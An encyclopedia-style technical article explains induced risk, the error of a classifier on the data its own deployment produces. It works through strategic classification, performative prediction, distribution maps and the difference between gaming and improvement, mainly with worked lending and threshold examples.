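# Induced risk: the error of a classifier on the data its own deployment produces

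## Ordinary risk and the assumption that deployment breaks

Induced risk, a concept from machine learning, is the expected error of a classifier on the data its own deployment produces. It matters wherever people or other systems can react to an automated decision, as loan applicants, prospective students and spammers can. Their reactions change the data the classifier receives, so its error rate may differ from the one its builders measured beforehand. Induced risk modifies an older and simpler quantity, ordinary risk, which the example of a lender deciding on loan applications can illustrate.

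### Risk on a fixed population

The lender records features of each applicant, such as income, debt and savings, written together as X. Each applicant also has a label Y, which is +1 if they would repay and −1 if they would default. A classifier h is a rule that takes in the features and returns one of the two labels, and the lender approves the loan when h(X) = +1. The lender chooses h from a hypothesis class, a permitted set of rules such as all those that add up weighted features and approve anyone whose total is above a cutoff.

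Suppose the lender looks only at debt, sorts it into three bands, and knows how 1,000 applicants would turn out. The figures are invented.

| Debt | Applicants | Would repay (+1) | Would default (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Middle | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| High | 300 | 90 | 210 |

Dividing the six counts on the right by 1,000 gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of features and label. The distribution before the lender deploys anything is the source distribution, D_S.

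A loss function puts a price on each possible mistake. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the prediction differs from the label and 0 when they agree. Risk, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it, is the expected loss of a classifier over the population:

R(h) = E[loss(h(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from D_S.

Under 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of a mistake, P(h(X) ≠ Y). A rule that approves people with low or middle debt misclassifies 40 + 120 + 90 = 250 of the 1,000 people, so its risk is 0.25. Approving only people with low debt gives a risk of 0.31, and approving everybody gives 0.37.

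No rule that uses only the debt band can have a risk below 0.25. The lender has to treat everyone within a band alike, so its best option is to approve bands where most people repay and reject bands where most default. This is the Bayes rule, which picks the more probable label at each value of X. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the general theorem that such a predictor has the least possible risk. The remaining error is called the Bayes error, or often irreducible error, and it exists because two applicants with identical records can still turn out differently. A poor choice of hypothesis class can add to this error. If the only permitted rules were "approve all" and "reject all", the lowest available risk would be 0.37, and the extra 0.12 would come from the restricted class.

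Lenders usually care about some mistakes more than others. If a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, approval is worthwhile only where the chance of repayment is at least 80 percent, so the middle band, at 60 percent, no longer qualifies. The rule with the fewest mistakes now has an expected loss of 0.73, against 0.43 for the stricter rule that approves only applicants with low debt. The best classifier therefore depends on the loss as well as the distribution.

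Real lenders have a sample of past applicants instead of the table, and they compute the average loss on that sample, called the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the classifier in the hypothesis class that makes this average smallest. Minimizing the 0-1 loss on a sample is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for linear rules, so practitioners usually minimize a smoother substitute such as the logistic loss. With either loss, using the sample average in place of the true risk relies on the assumption that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution that future cases will come from.

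### The applicant who reads the rule

In the formula for R(h), the classifier appears only in the loss, so the distribution D_S is the same whichever rule the lender picks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that standard risk minimization "assumes an immutable data-generating process impervious to any model's predictions".

It is often reasonable to assume that deploying a classifier won't change the data. The first worked example in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* is predicting the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell, and the prediction has no effect on the rings. Loan applicants, however, can change their behavior to get a different decision.

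*Induced Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a lender that scores applicants with weights of 2 on income, 3 on education level, −10 on debt and 5 on savings. One applicant has an income of $6,000, a college education, $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. A dollar of debt lowers the score by twice as much as a dollar of savings raises it, so the applicant spends all of the savings on paying down the debt, and applies with $20,000 of debt and no savings. With amounts counted in thousands of dollars, the applicant loses 100 points on savings and gains 200 on debt, which raises the score by 100.

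The move raises the score by 100 points but leaves savings minus debt at −$20,000. It may make the person a slightly better borrower, because they have less interest to pay, or a worse one, because they have no savings left for a bad month.

Suppose the lender in the table announces that it approves applicants with low or middle debt, and 100 of the 300 high-debt applicants use their savings to move into the middle band. If the move doesn't change who repays, 30 of the 100 would repay, the same rate as in the high band overall. The lender used to reject all 100 and was wrong about the 30 who would have repaid. It now approves all 100 and is wrong about the 70 who won't. Total mistakes rise from 250 to 290, so the rule's risk rises from the measured 0.25 to 0.29, even though the same people are applying.

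Assume instead that clearing the debt makes them more likely to repay, and that 60 of the 100 now do, the same rate as others in the middle band. The lender is then wrong about 40 of them, and the error rate is 0.26. The two cases are usually called gaming, where a person's features change but the true label does not, and improvement, where both change.

The lender could not have foreseen either outcome by testing the rule on held-out data. Such a test guards against a rule that has merely memorized its training data, but the test examples also come from people who applied before there was a rule to respond to. The Bayes error is irreducible only for a given distribution, so it can change after deployment too. In the gaming case, the lowest error that any rule based on debt bands can achieve rises from 0.25 on the old data to 0.29 on the new data.

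Deploying a classifier can change the data even if applicants don't know its rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) give the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. The lender's own action changes the label, though the applicant's features stay the same.

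### Covariate shift, target shift and domain adaptation

Machine learning already had names for changes of distribution, and two of them recur in work on induced risk.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X without a change in P(Y|X). The improvement case above is an example, since the middle band grows from 300 people to 400 and the high band shrinks to 200, while the repayment rates within the bands stay at 90, 60 and 30 percent. In the gaming case, P(Y|X) changes too, because the newcomers lower the middle band's repayment rate from 60 percent to 52.5. Liu and colleagues call covariate shift a natural assumption when people respond strategically. It is natural in their model, where a person's true qualification is a function of the features and changes with them, but it is wrong for applicants who only rearrange their accounts.

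Target shift, also called label shift, is a change in the distribution of Y that leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Suppose that reliable borrowers hear they do well with this lender and apply in greater numbers, so that repayers go from 63 to 70 percent of applicants. The mix of debts stays the same among repayers and among defaulters. The rule that approves low and middle debt misclassifies one repayer in seven and about 43 percent of defaulters, so its risk falls to roughly 0.23, which shows that a response to a classifier can lower its error as well as raise it.

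Many induced changes fit neither description. The bank's interest rate, for one, can change P(Y|X) directly.

Domain adaptation deals with such shifts by training a classifier on one distribution for use on another. It ordinarily assumes that the second distribution does not depend on the classifier. A lender opening a branch in a new city will meet different applicants there, but its choice of classifier does not change them. If the new city differs only by covariate shift, the standard remedy is to reweight the old data. If 40 percent of the city's applicants have low debt, 40 percent middle and 20 percent high, each old middle-band record counts for 4/3 and each high-band record for 2/3, and the lender trains on the weighted records as usual.

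The same arithmetic holds when the lender's own rule causes the shift, but the weights now depend on the rule. Approving only low debt would have given people a reason to aim for the low band, which would have changed the weights. Each candidate classifier produces its own target distribution, so there is no single one to adapt to. The lender also can't observe that distribution in advance, as it could in the new city, because applicants don't respond to a rule until it is in force.

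### How the notion got its name

Economists studied this problem long before computer scientists did, and by 1954 they had worked out conditions under which a published forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner remark that researchers in statistics and machine learning overlooked this work.

In classification, this line of work starts around 2010. *Induction over Strategic Agents* considers a decision maker who must classify self-interested agents that may alter their characteristics to get a favorable result. It shows how to find a rule that anticipates these changes while still respecting a principle of risk minimization. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer modelled learning against an adversary as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds.

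*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; published 2016) gave the problem the form most later work has used. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and another, Contestant, sees it and may change the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes the input only if doing so costs less than 2. In the paper's opening example, a school notices that the number of books in a household predicts success well, and applicants' parents respond by filling the attic with unread books.

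Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on the altered input matches the true label of the original one. One minus this payoff is the induced risk of Jury's classifier for a population that games and never improves. Brückner and Scheffer had defined their equilibrium on the training sample, but Hardt and colleagues defined theirs on the underlying distribution, which makes it a statement about risk. They also found efficient, nearly optimal algorithms for one natural class of costs, and showed that closely approximating the best payoff is NP-hard for costs in general.

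*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) extended the single game to many rounds. It compares the learner's average loss with that of the best fixed classifier, accounting for how agents would have responded differently to that classifier. In another extension, *Strategic Recourse in Linear Classification* (2020), Chen, Wang and Liu separated features that people ought to be encouraged to change, such as work experience, from features they can merely manipulate, such as the stated purpose of a loan. Their lender wants an accurate classifier that also lets rejected applicants gain approval by changing only the first kind of feature.

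Perdomo and co-authors then dropped the game-theoretic setup. They assumed only a distribution map, a function from each model to the distribution that results from deploying it, without specifying why the data change or whether anyone is being strategic. They called a model's expected loss on the distribution it produces the performative risk, and they note that strategic classification is a special case of their framework.

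The name "induced risk" appeared a year later, in the 2021 preprint *Induced Domain Adaptation*, which was published at the machine learning conference ICML as *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023). The work added a question from domain adaptation about how much someone with only source data can say about a classifier's error after people have responded to the classifier. The preprint places induced risk in the same category as performative risk, but holds that the two concepts differ in how much one needs to know about the resulting distribution. Both terms refer to the same quantity, so the difference is in the information available to the analyst.

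Induced risk in the strict sense uses 0-1 loss. With a general loss ℓ it becomes the induced ℓ-risk, which is another name for performative risk. A classifier with the least induced risk is called induced-optimal here and "performatively optimal" in work on performative prediction. "Strategic classification" is narrower because it refers to a particular cause of the shift. Both older labels remain in use. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) has a section on strategic classification and still takes its definition from the game of Jury and Contestant.

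## The induced distribution

For each rule the lender might adopt, there is a table of debts and repayments that it would see afterwards. The distribution map collects these tables. It assigns to every classifier h a joint distribution D(h) over features and labels, the one that results from deploying h on the source population:

D : H → Δ(X × Y)

Here H is the hypothesis class, and Δ(X × Y) is the set of probability distributions over feature-label pairs. When the lender approved low and middle debt, 100 people moved down from the high band, and the new counts gave the map's value for that rule. A rule approving only low debt would have given a different value.

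The induced distribution depends on the original population as well as on the rule. Suppose a third of high-debt people move to the middle band whenever that is enough for approval. In the lender's original population of 1,000, the middle band grows from 300 people to 400. In the new city, where the low-, middle- and high-debt bands hold 400, 400 and 200 people, the middle band grows from 400 to about 467. Chen and colleagues note that the strict notation is therefore D_S(h), but they drop the subscript for brevity.

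Ordinary risk is the special case in which D(h) is the same for every h. In any other case, calculating D(h) requires specifying the mechanism by which deploying h changes the data.

### Deployment as an intervention

D(h) can differ from the data a lender collects while h is in use. Suppose a lender uses a strict rule h only when the economy is bad. In good years 30 percent of applicants would default, in bad years 50 percent, and half of all years are bad. The data collected under the strict rule therefore has a default rate of 50 percent. But if the rule doesn't affect who applies or repays, using it every year would give a rate of 40 percent, which is the rate in D(h).

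Perdomo and colleagues suggest reading the map causally, as the result of an intervention that sets the model's parameters. The standard notation for an intervention is do(x). *External Validity* (2015) explains that this means taking a model of how each variable arises, replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the lender's case, the function replaced is the lender's usual way of choosing a rule based on the economy. The induced distribution is then P(X, Y | do(deploy h)). *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the same notation for forecasts, writing P(Y | do(F)) for the distribution of an outcome once someone has issued forecast F.

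The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know whether their own model is changing their data. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) proposed an experimental test. For some of the incoming cases, the test ignores the model and assigns labels in a checkerboard pattern. It divides the range of a feature into blocks, gives neighboring blocks opposite labels, and swaps the labels after a fixed number of cases. If predictions affect future data, the number of similar cases should grow or shrink differently depending on which label a block has just received. Changes with an outside cause, such as a recession, should not follow the swaps. In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test detected feedback more often when there were more cases between swaps, and it raised a false alarm in up to 20 percent of runs. The test would be expensive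 for a real lender, which would have to approve or reject some applicants according to the checkerboard pattern instead of the model's predictions.

### Strategic response

In the most studied mechanism, people change their features to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues write it as a sampling procedure that draws a person (x, y) from the source distribution, finds the new features x′ that give this person the most utility after subtracting the cost of the change, and returns (x′, y). This models gaming because the person keeps the old label y.

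Chen and colleagues work through a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Each person has one feature, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the classifier accepts anyone at or above a threshold τ. Moving from x to x′ brings a utility of

u(x, x′) = h(x′) − h(x) − c(x, x′),

where the cost c(x, x′) is the distance between the two points. As in the game of Jury and Contestant, acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. No two points in the interval are more than 1 apart, so every rejected person would gain by moving. What holds them back is a budget B, the most that anyone can spend. People below τ − B can't reach the threshold, people above τ have no reason to move, and those in between try.

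If they all chose the best response, they would all stop exactly at τ, the cheapest accepted point. Chen and colleagues add chance in two places. An attempt from x succeeds with probability 1 − (τ − x)/B, so people close to the threshold usually get across and people at the edge of their budget hardly ever do. Those who fail stay where they were. Those who succeed land at a random point between τ and x + B, the furthest they could afford to go. (The main text of the paper prints a different interval, but the proof uses this one.)

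The weight at x is the new density of people there divided by the old density. It is above 1 where people have gathered and below 1 where they have left. The weights below assume that the threshold is at least B from both ends of the interval.

| Feature x | Weight | Example with τ = 0.6 and B = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below τ − B | 1 | 1 at x = 0.3 |
| From τ − B up to τ | (τ − x)/B | 0.5 at x = 0.5 |
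| From τ up to τ + B | (τ + 2B − x)/B | 1.5 at x = 0.7 |
| Above τ + B | 1 | 1 at x = 0.9 |

Just below the threshold, the people who remain at x are the ones who failed, a share (τ − x)/B of those who started there. A person who starts at z, just below the threshold, succeeds with probability (z + B − τ)/B and then lands uniformly on an interval of length z + B − τ above it. Dividing the probability by the length shows that each starting point from which people can reach x adds the same density there, 1/B. These starting points run from x − B to τ, so together they add (τ + B − x)/B to the original density of 1.

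In the numerical example, 20 percent of people try to move and half of them succeed, so the classifier accepts 50 percent of the population instead of 40 percent. The weight falls to almost 0 just below 0.6 and is 2 at 0.6.

The weights determine only the features. For the labels, Chen and colleagues assume covariate shift, so a person who moves to 0.7 becomes as likely to be qualified as the people who started there.

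### Replicator dynamics

People can also change what they do in response to seeing how others fare. Chen and colleagues model this with replicator dynamics, a tool from evolutionary game theory. It treats the two labels as strategies, here repaying and defaulting, and assumes that people imitate successful peers. Each label's share of the population is multiplied by its "fitness" and divided by the average fitness. If p is the share of people with label +1 before deployment and p(h) is the share afterwards,

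p(h) / p = Fitness(+1) / average fitness.

Chen and colleagues take the fitness of a label to be the classifier's accuracy on people with that label. For +1 this is the true positive rate, TPR, the fraction of repayers whom the lender approves. The average over the whole population is the overall accuracy, 1 − Err, where Err is the source risk. This gives

p(h) = p · TPR / (1 − Err).

The rule that approves low and middle debt accepts 540 of the 630 repayers and has a source risk of 0.25. The share of applicants who repay therefore rises from 63 percent to 0.63 × (540/630) / 0.75, or 72 percent. This is a target shift, since the model changes only the shares of the two labels. In general, repayers become more common when the classifier is more accurate on them than on defaulters.

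Accuracy is a strange measure of success for defaulters because it counts them as successful when the lender turns them down, though they presumably wanted the money. If fitness were the approval rate instead, the same rule would raise the share of repayers to 77 percent. Under the stricter rule, which approves only applicants with low debt, the share of repayers falls to 52 percent when fitness is accuracy but rises to 90 percent when it is the approval rate.

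### What the definition leaves open

For a given mechanism, the map can still be specified in several ways, depending partly on what people react to. An applicant who has read the lender's weights reacts to the model's parameters, a borrower whose interest rate depends on estimated risk reacts to a score, and someone who is refused a loan reacts to a decision.

Two classifiers that make the same decisions can induce different distributions if people respond to the model's parameters. In a credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, people try to lower their predicted risk of default by shifting their adjustable features from x to x − εθ, where θ holds the weights of a logistic model and ε measures how easily features change. Doubling all the weights and the intercept leaves every decision at a 50 percent cutoff unchanged, but people would move twice as far. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*,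 a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, quotes a remark that nobody will react to particular parameter values "unless the population being modelled consists mostly of data scientists". The survey describes an alternative that requires two models with identical outputs to induce identical distributions.

Under a narrower assumption, called outcome performativity, the prediction for a person can change only that person's label. The survey's example is a school district that predicts which students will graduate and gives extra help to those at risk. The students' past records stay the same, but their chances of graduating improve. The assumption fails if flagging one student takes a tutor away from another, because the second student's outcome then depends on the first student's prediction. It also fails for navigation apps, because a driver's travel time depends on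 the routes the app recommends to other drivers.

When to measure D(h) is also an open question. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a model works. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the usual setup assumes the data settle eventually and takes D(h) to be the settled state. For replicator dynamics, the choice of time makes a large difference. Applying the formula once gives the lender 72 percent repayers. If the lender keeps the rule and people go on imitating each other, the share rises to 80 percent after the next round and 85 percent after the round after that, and approaches 100 percent in the long run.

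Repeating the step in this way also drops Perdomo and colleagues' assumption that a model induces the same distribution whenever it is deployed, regardless of what came before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a map stateless. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced it with a transition map, Tr(d; θ), which depends on the current distribution d as well as on the new model. They argue that the cost of changing one's features depends on one's current features, which depend in turn on earlier rules. For example, an applicant who cleared a debt to satisfy last year's rule starts this year without that debt. The notation D_S(h) can also express this dependence on earlier rules if the source distribution is updated after every deployment, as Chen and colleagues do in an experiment with credit scores.

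In the simplest stateful map of Brown and colleagues, a fraction δ of the distribution responds to the new model in each round and the rest stays as it was:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

With δ = 0.7, as in one of their simulations, the new response makes up 70 percent of the data after one round, 91 percent after two and 97 percent after three. A lender that changes its rule every round sees the response to each rule only blended with older data. If it keeps one model in place, the blend approaches D(θ), a fixed point that deploying the same model again leaves unchanged. In another of their examples, some groups hear about each model several rounds late.

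Finally, some people may not react at all. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model in which only rejected people change, by copying features from randomly chosen others. Suppose the lender rejects its 300 high-debt applicants and each of them takes on the debt band of a random member of the original population. About 120 end up in the low band, 90 in the middle and 90 back in the high band. The low, middle and high bands go from 400, 300 and 300 people to 520, 390 and 90. The induced distribution still moves toward what the lender approves, even though nobody in this model calculates a best response.

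### Sensitivity

Theorems about induced risk usually need some limit on how abruptly the data can change from one model to another. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for every two parameter vectors θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖₂.

The left-hand side is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, between the two distributions. It is the smallest average distance that earth must move to turn a heap shaped like one distribution into a heap shaped like the other. The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two parameter vectors. A bound of this form is called a Lipschitz condition. When ε = 0, the distribution is the same for every parameter vector, as in ordinary risk.

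The credit simulation satisfies this condition. People move from x to x − εθ, so replacing θ with θ′ changes anyone's position by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. Perdomo and colleagues also give a map that violates the condition for every ε. It has a single parameter θ, and the outcome is always 1 when θ is below 0.5 and always 0 otherwise. Raising θ from 0.499 to 0.5 therefore moves the whole distribution a distance of 1.

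The condition limits movement between distributions, but each distribution can still have an odd shape. In the threshold example without the element of chance, everyone within reach moves exactly to τ, which puts a fraction B of the population at one point. If τ rises by a small amount s, nearly all of these people move up by s, while a fraction s of the population, at the edge of the budget, can no longer reach the threshold and drops back by about B. The total movement is about 2Bs, so the map is 2B-sensitive. With B = 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.4, even though every induced distribution has a fifth of the population at the threshold.

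The value of ε also depends on the units of the data. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes ε without changing anyone's behavior. A given ε means little unless compared with properties of the loss, as in the theorems on retraining.

For stateful maps, Brown and colleagues limit the effect of the previous distribution in the same way as they limit the effect of the model. If their ε is below 1, repeatedly deploying one model leads to the same fixed point from any starting distribution.

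### The missing pile at the threshold

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) object to the standard microfoundations, which are the assumptions about individual behavior used to derive a population's response. Standard models of strategic classification assume that people know the classifier exactly and maximize their utility. Such people either move just far enough to be accepted, which piles them up at the threshold, or don't move at all. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if these people's responses change the distribution, the new distribution must have a discontinuity and an empty stretch below the threshold, because anybody there would have gained by crossing.

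Common refinements of the model don't remove the problem. Differences in people's costs affect whether they move but not where they stop. If people maximize utility only approximately, the pile spreads out, but there is still a gap just short of the threshold where nobody ends up.

The paper compares this prediction with four sets of observations:

- In 2003 data on FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. The distribution of scores looks continuous.
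- Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews. An earlier study found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points.
- Scores on New York high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, because teachers nudged students over it while grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.
- In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid participants if it guessed that they had a high income. When participants could see the rule's coefficients, they tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but with a lot of variation. Without the coefficients, they often moved in the wrong direction.

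The credit scores are weak evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information. The absence of a jump on Yelp could mean that few owners bother with fake reviews. The Kenyan experiment is stronger evidence because it measured how individuals responded to a rule they could read. The exam scores show that the standard model can be right when people know the rule and control the outcome precisely. Teachers grading exams meet both conditions, but few loan applicants have that much control over their records.

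The choice of model affects the lender's decisions. With a single feature and under mild conditions, Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the standard model with a broad class of alternatives in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the threshold drops. The standard model gives the highest induced-optimal threshold in the class, and therefore the highest "social burden", the average cost qualified people bear to be accepted. A lender that wrongly assumes perfect gaming will make honest applicants meet a higher threshold than necessary. The standard model is also fragile, because stable classifiers no longer exist in this setting if even a small fraction of people never react.

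Their alternative is the noisy response model. Each person best-responds to θ + ξ instead of θ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero, drawn separately for each person. If the true threshold is 0.6, someone who believes it is 0.57 may move to 0.57 and get rejected, while someone who believes it is 0.65 overshoots. The pile at the threshold therefore spreads out on both sides, and the gap fills in. As the errors shrink, the model approaches the standard one. The model satisfies what the paper calls aggregate smoothness. This means that the error rate of one classifier on the data induced by another varies smoothly with the classifier being evaluated, and that its rate of change is continuous in both classifiers.

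The random landing points that Chen and colleagues use remove the pile, but the density still jumps from almost 0 to 2 because people who fail stay where they started and nobody lands just short of the threshold.

### How much the deployer knows

A lender can write down any of these maps, but it can't tell from the definition which one is true. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems by how much access the deployer has to the map:

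| Level | What the deployer has | Example for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Samples of responses to models it has really deployed | Applications received under each past rule |
| 1b | A simulator that produces responses to any model, but whose workings are hidden | Software that returns simulated applicants for any proposed rule |
| 2a | A formula for how people change, plus samples of people before they change | Old applications and the rule x − εθ |
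| 2b | A formula for the full probability density of D(θ) | The threshold example with uniform features |

Real deployments start at level 1a, but many published methods need more than that. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map from real deployments. Doing so would mean deploying many different models and recording how each changed the data, which could be expensive or unethical and would still cover only the models tried. To test the methods, researchers usually take a real dataset, such as credit records, and add an invented response. These experiments show how a method performs if people behave as assumed, but they don't test that assumption.

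A deployer can try to move from level 1a to level 2 by fitting a formula to the responses it has seen. This introduces error from the finite sample, which shrinks as data accumulate, and error from choosing a family of formulas that doesn't contain the true map, which more data won't remove. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) proposes a family in which people choose among a finite set of actions with random costs, and a way to choose which models to deploy in order to learn the map efficiently. With noisy response, the lender may not have to deploy anything, because Jagadeesan and colleagues show that it can estimate the map by gathering information about individuals' costs and the size of their errors.

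Outcome performativity is much easier to learn, because with two possible labels the lender needs only two numbers for each kind of person, the chance of label +1 after a positive prediction and the chance after a negative one. Even then, data from a single model may not be enough. If a school district's model flags every student with failing grades, and every flagged student gets a tutor, the records include no failing students who went without a tutor. The district can't tell how much the tutoring affects failing students' graduation rate, however many years of records it has.

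## Induced risk for 0-1 loss

Once a lender has settled on a distribution map, it can calculate how often a rule would be wrong after people have responded to it. Chen and colleagues define the induced risk of a classifier h as

Err_{D(h)}(h) = P_{D(h)}(h(X) ≠ Y).

This is the probability that the prediction h(X) differs from the label Y for a person drawn from the induced distribution D(h).

The classifier appears twice on each side of the formula because it both makes the predictions and shapes the data. In ordinary risk, Err_{D_S}(h), it only makes the predictions. Adjusting a lender's classifier therefore affects induced risk by changing whom the lender approves at given features and by changing the features, and perhaps the labels, that people have when they apply.

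Using a different classifier for each role separates the two effects. Suppose the lender deploys g and then grades h on the resulting data:

Err_{D(g)}(h) = P_{D(g)}(h(X) ≠ Y).

This is the decoupled risk, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced as the "decoupled performative risk". A lender estimates a decoupled risk whenever it tests a proposed rule on applications received under the current one. When g and h are the same classifier, the decoupled risk is the induced risk.

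### A threshold within reach

Suppose each person has one feature x, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and is qualified (Y = +1) exactly when x is at least 0.5. The classifier accepts everyone at or above a threshold t. Anyone up to 0.2 below t moves to t, and everyone else stays where they are. This is the strategic response described earlier, without the randomness. Assume first that people are gaming, so those who move keep their original labels.

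Before anyone responds, the classifier is wrong about the people between t and 0.5, so its source risk is |t − 0.5|. After people respond, it accepts everyone who started at t − 0.2 or higher. If t is at least 0.2, it is then wrong about the people who started between t − 0.2 and 0.5, so its induced risk is |t − 0.7|.

The threshold t = 0.5 has a source risk of 0 and an induced risk of 0.2, because everyone who started between 0.3 and 0.5 is accepted. The threshold t = 0.7 has a source risk of 0.2, because it rejects the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7. But those people can all reach 0.7, and no unqualified person can, so the induced risk is 0. The source-optimal classifier is therefore t = 0.5, and the induced-optimal classifier is t = 0.7.

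The decoupled risks for three thresholds form a table, with the induced risks in bold on the diagonal.

| Source of the data | Risk of t = 0.5 | Risk of t = 0.6 | Risk of t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After deploying 0.5 | **0.2** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After deploying 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.1** | 0.2 |
| After deploying 0.7 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

In the third row, everyone who started between 0.4 and 0.6 is now at 0.6, and half of them are qualified. A threshold of 0.6 accepts them all and misclassifies the unqualified half, which is 0.1 of the population. A threshold of 0.7 rejects them all, so it misclassifies the qualified half and also the people between 0.6 and 0.7, for a total of 0.2.

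Ordinary training selects the classifier with the smallest number in the top row. The induced-optimal classifier has the smallest number on the diagonal, and a stable classifier has the smallest number in its own row. The threshold 0.7 is both induced-optimal and stable. The threshold 0.6 has a higher induced risk but is also stable, even against thresholds not in the table.

Each deployment gives the lender the data for one row. After deploying 0.5, the lender can calculate the risk of every other threshold on the new applications, but only the risk of 0.5 is an induced risk. In that row, the threshold 0.7 has a risk of 0.2, no better than the rule already in use, so the lender cannot tell from this row that deploying 0.7 would eliminate its errors.

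### When the labels follow the features

Now suppose people make the same moves but really change. For example, the feature might be a skill, so someone who moves from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes qualified. This is improvement, and the induced risks are different.

| Threshold | Source risk | Induced risk, gaming | Induced risk, improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
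| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 now has zero induced risk. Everyone who moves to such a threshold ends up qualified, and everyone who was qualified at the start can reach it. Above 0.7, some qualified people are too far away to reach the threshold. Below 0.5, people stop moving before they are qualified, so a threshold of 0.49 has an induced risk of 0.21. The lender can therefore set the threshold up to 0.2 too high without losing accuracy, but setting it even slightly too low causes many errors.

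*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of example to show that improvement can make learning easier. Usually, a learner with a finite sample can't expect to find the exact threshold, so some error remains. If people can improve, the learner only needs a threshold at or slightly above the true one. The paper's method sets the threshold at the lowest qualified person in the sample, which is never below 0.5. The induced risk is then zero as long as at least one person in the sample falls between 0.5 and 0.7. With 21 people, the chance that none does is 0.8²¹, or just under 1 percent.

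They also simulated improvement on three real datasets and one synthetic one. Models trained to avoid false acceptances sometimes started with higher error, but their error fell quickly, in some cases to zero, as people became able to improve by larger amounts.

Improvement can also make learning harder. In one construction by Attias and colleagues, people are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those in the middle half can't move, and they are all qualified except at a single point b. Those in the outer quarters are unqualified but can move anywhere. Ordinary learning can ignore b, because the chance of meeting someone there is zero. But if the classifier accepts b, everyone in the outer quarters might move there, and the lender would wrongly accept half the population. No finite sample reveals where b is, and a classifier that avoids the danger by accepting very few points rejects qualified people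 who can't move. Attias and colleagues prove that the expected error is at least a quarter for any learning method. Their proof assumes that people who could move to several accepted points choose one that leaves them unqualified, if there is one. This assumption is pessimistic, but the construction shows that a point with zero probability in the source distribution can have high probability in the induced one.

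### Which label counts

In the threshold example, the induced risk of t = 0.5 is 0.2 under gaming and 0 under improvement, even though people make the same moves and the lender makes the same decisions in both cases. Induced risk is therefore undefined until we specify whether a person who moves keeps the old label or gets the label that matches the new features.

Strategic classification normally uses the old label. If Δ_h(x) is the point to which a person at x moves in response to h, the strategic error is

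P_{D_S}(h(Δ_h(X)) ≠ Y).

The classifier sees the new features, but the population and the labels come from the source distribution. This is the error that Jury tries to minimize in the game of Hardt and colleagues. The definition by Chen and colleagues has no Δ_h, and Y can change along with X. The two definitions give the same error if people only game the classifier, meaning they change X without changing Y.

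Real responses can mix gaming and improvement. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, divide the features into causal ones, which affect the label, and correlative ones, which only help to predict it. They compare the classifier's decision with the label a person has after the causal features change. If there are no causal features, this reduces to the strategic error. In the threshold example, if a random half of the unqualified people who move really improve, the induced risk of t = 0.5 is 0.1, halfway between its values under pure gaming and pure improvement.

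Horowitz and Rosenfeld also explain why gaming reduces the information in the data. After the lender deploys a threshold of 0.6, everyone who started between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same feature value. Half of them are qualified, and no amount of data from this distribution would help the lender tell which half.

Whether a response is gaming or improvement depends on whether the feature people change causes the outcome being predicted. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more will improve. But if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions will make an applicant look better without adding skill. Past applications could show the same correlation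 between contributions and skill in both cases.

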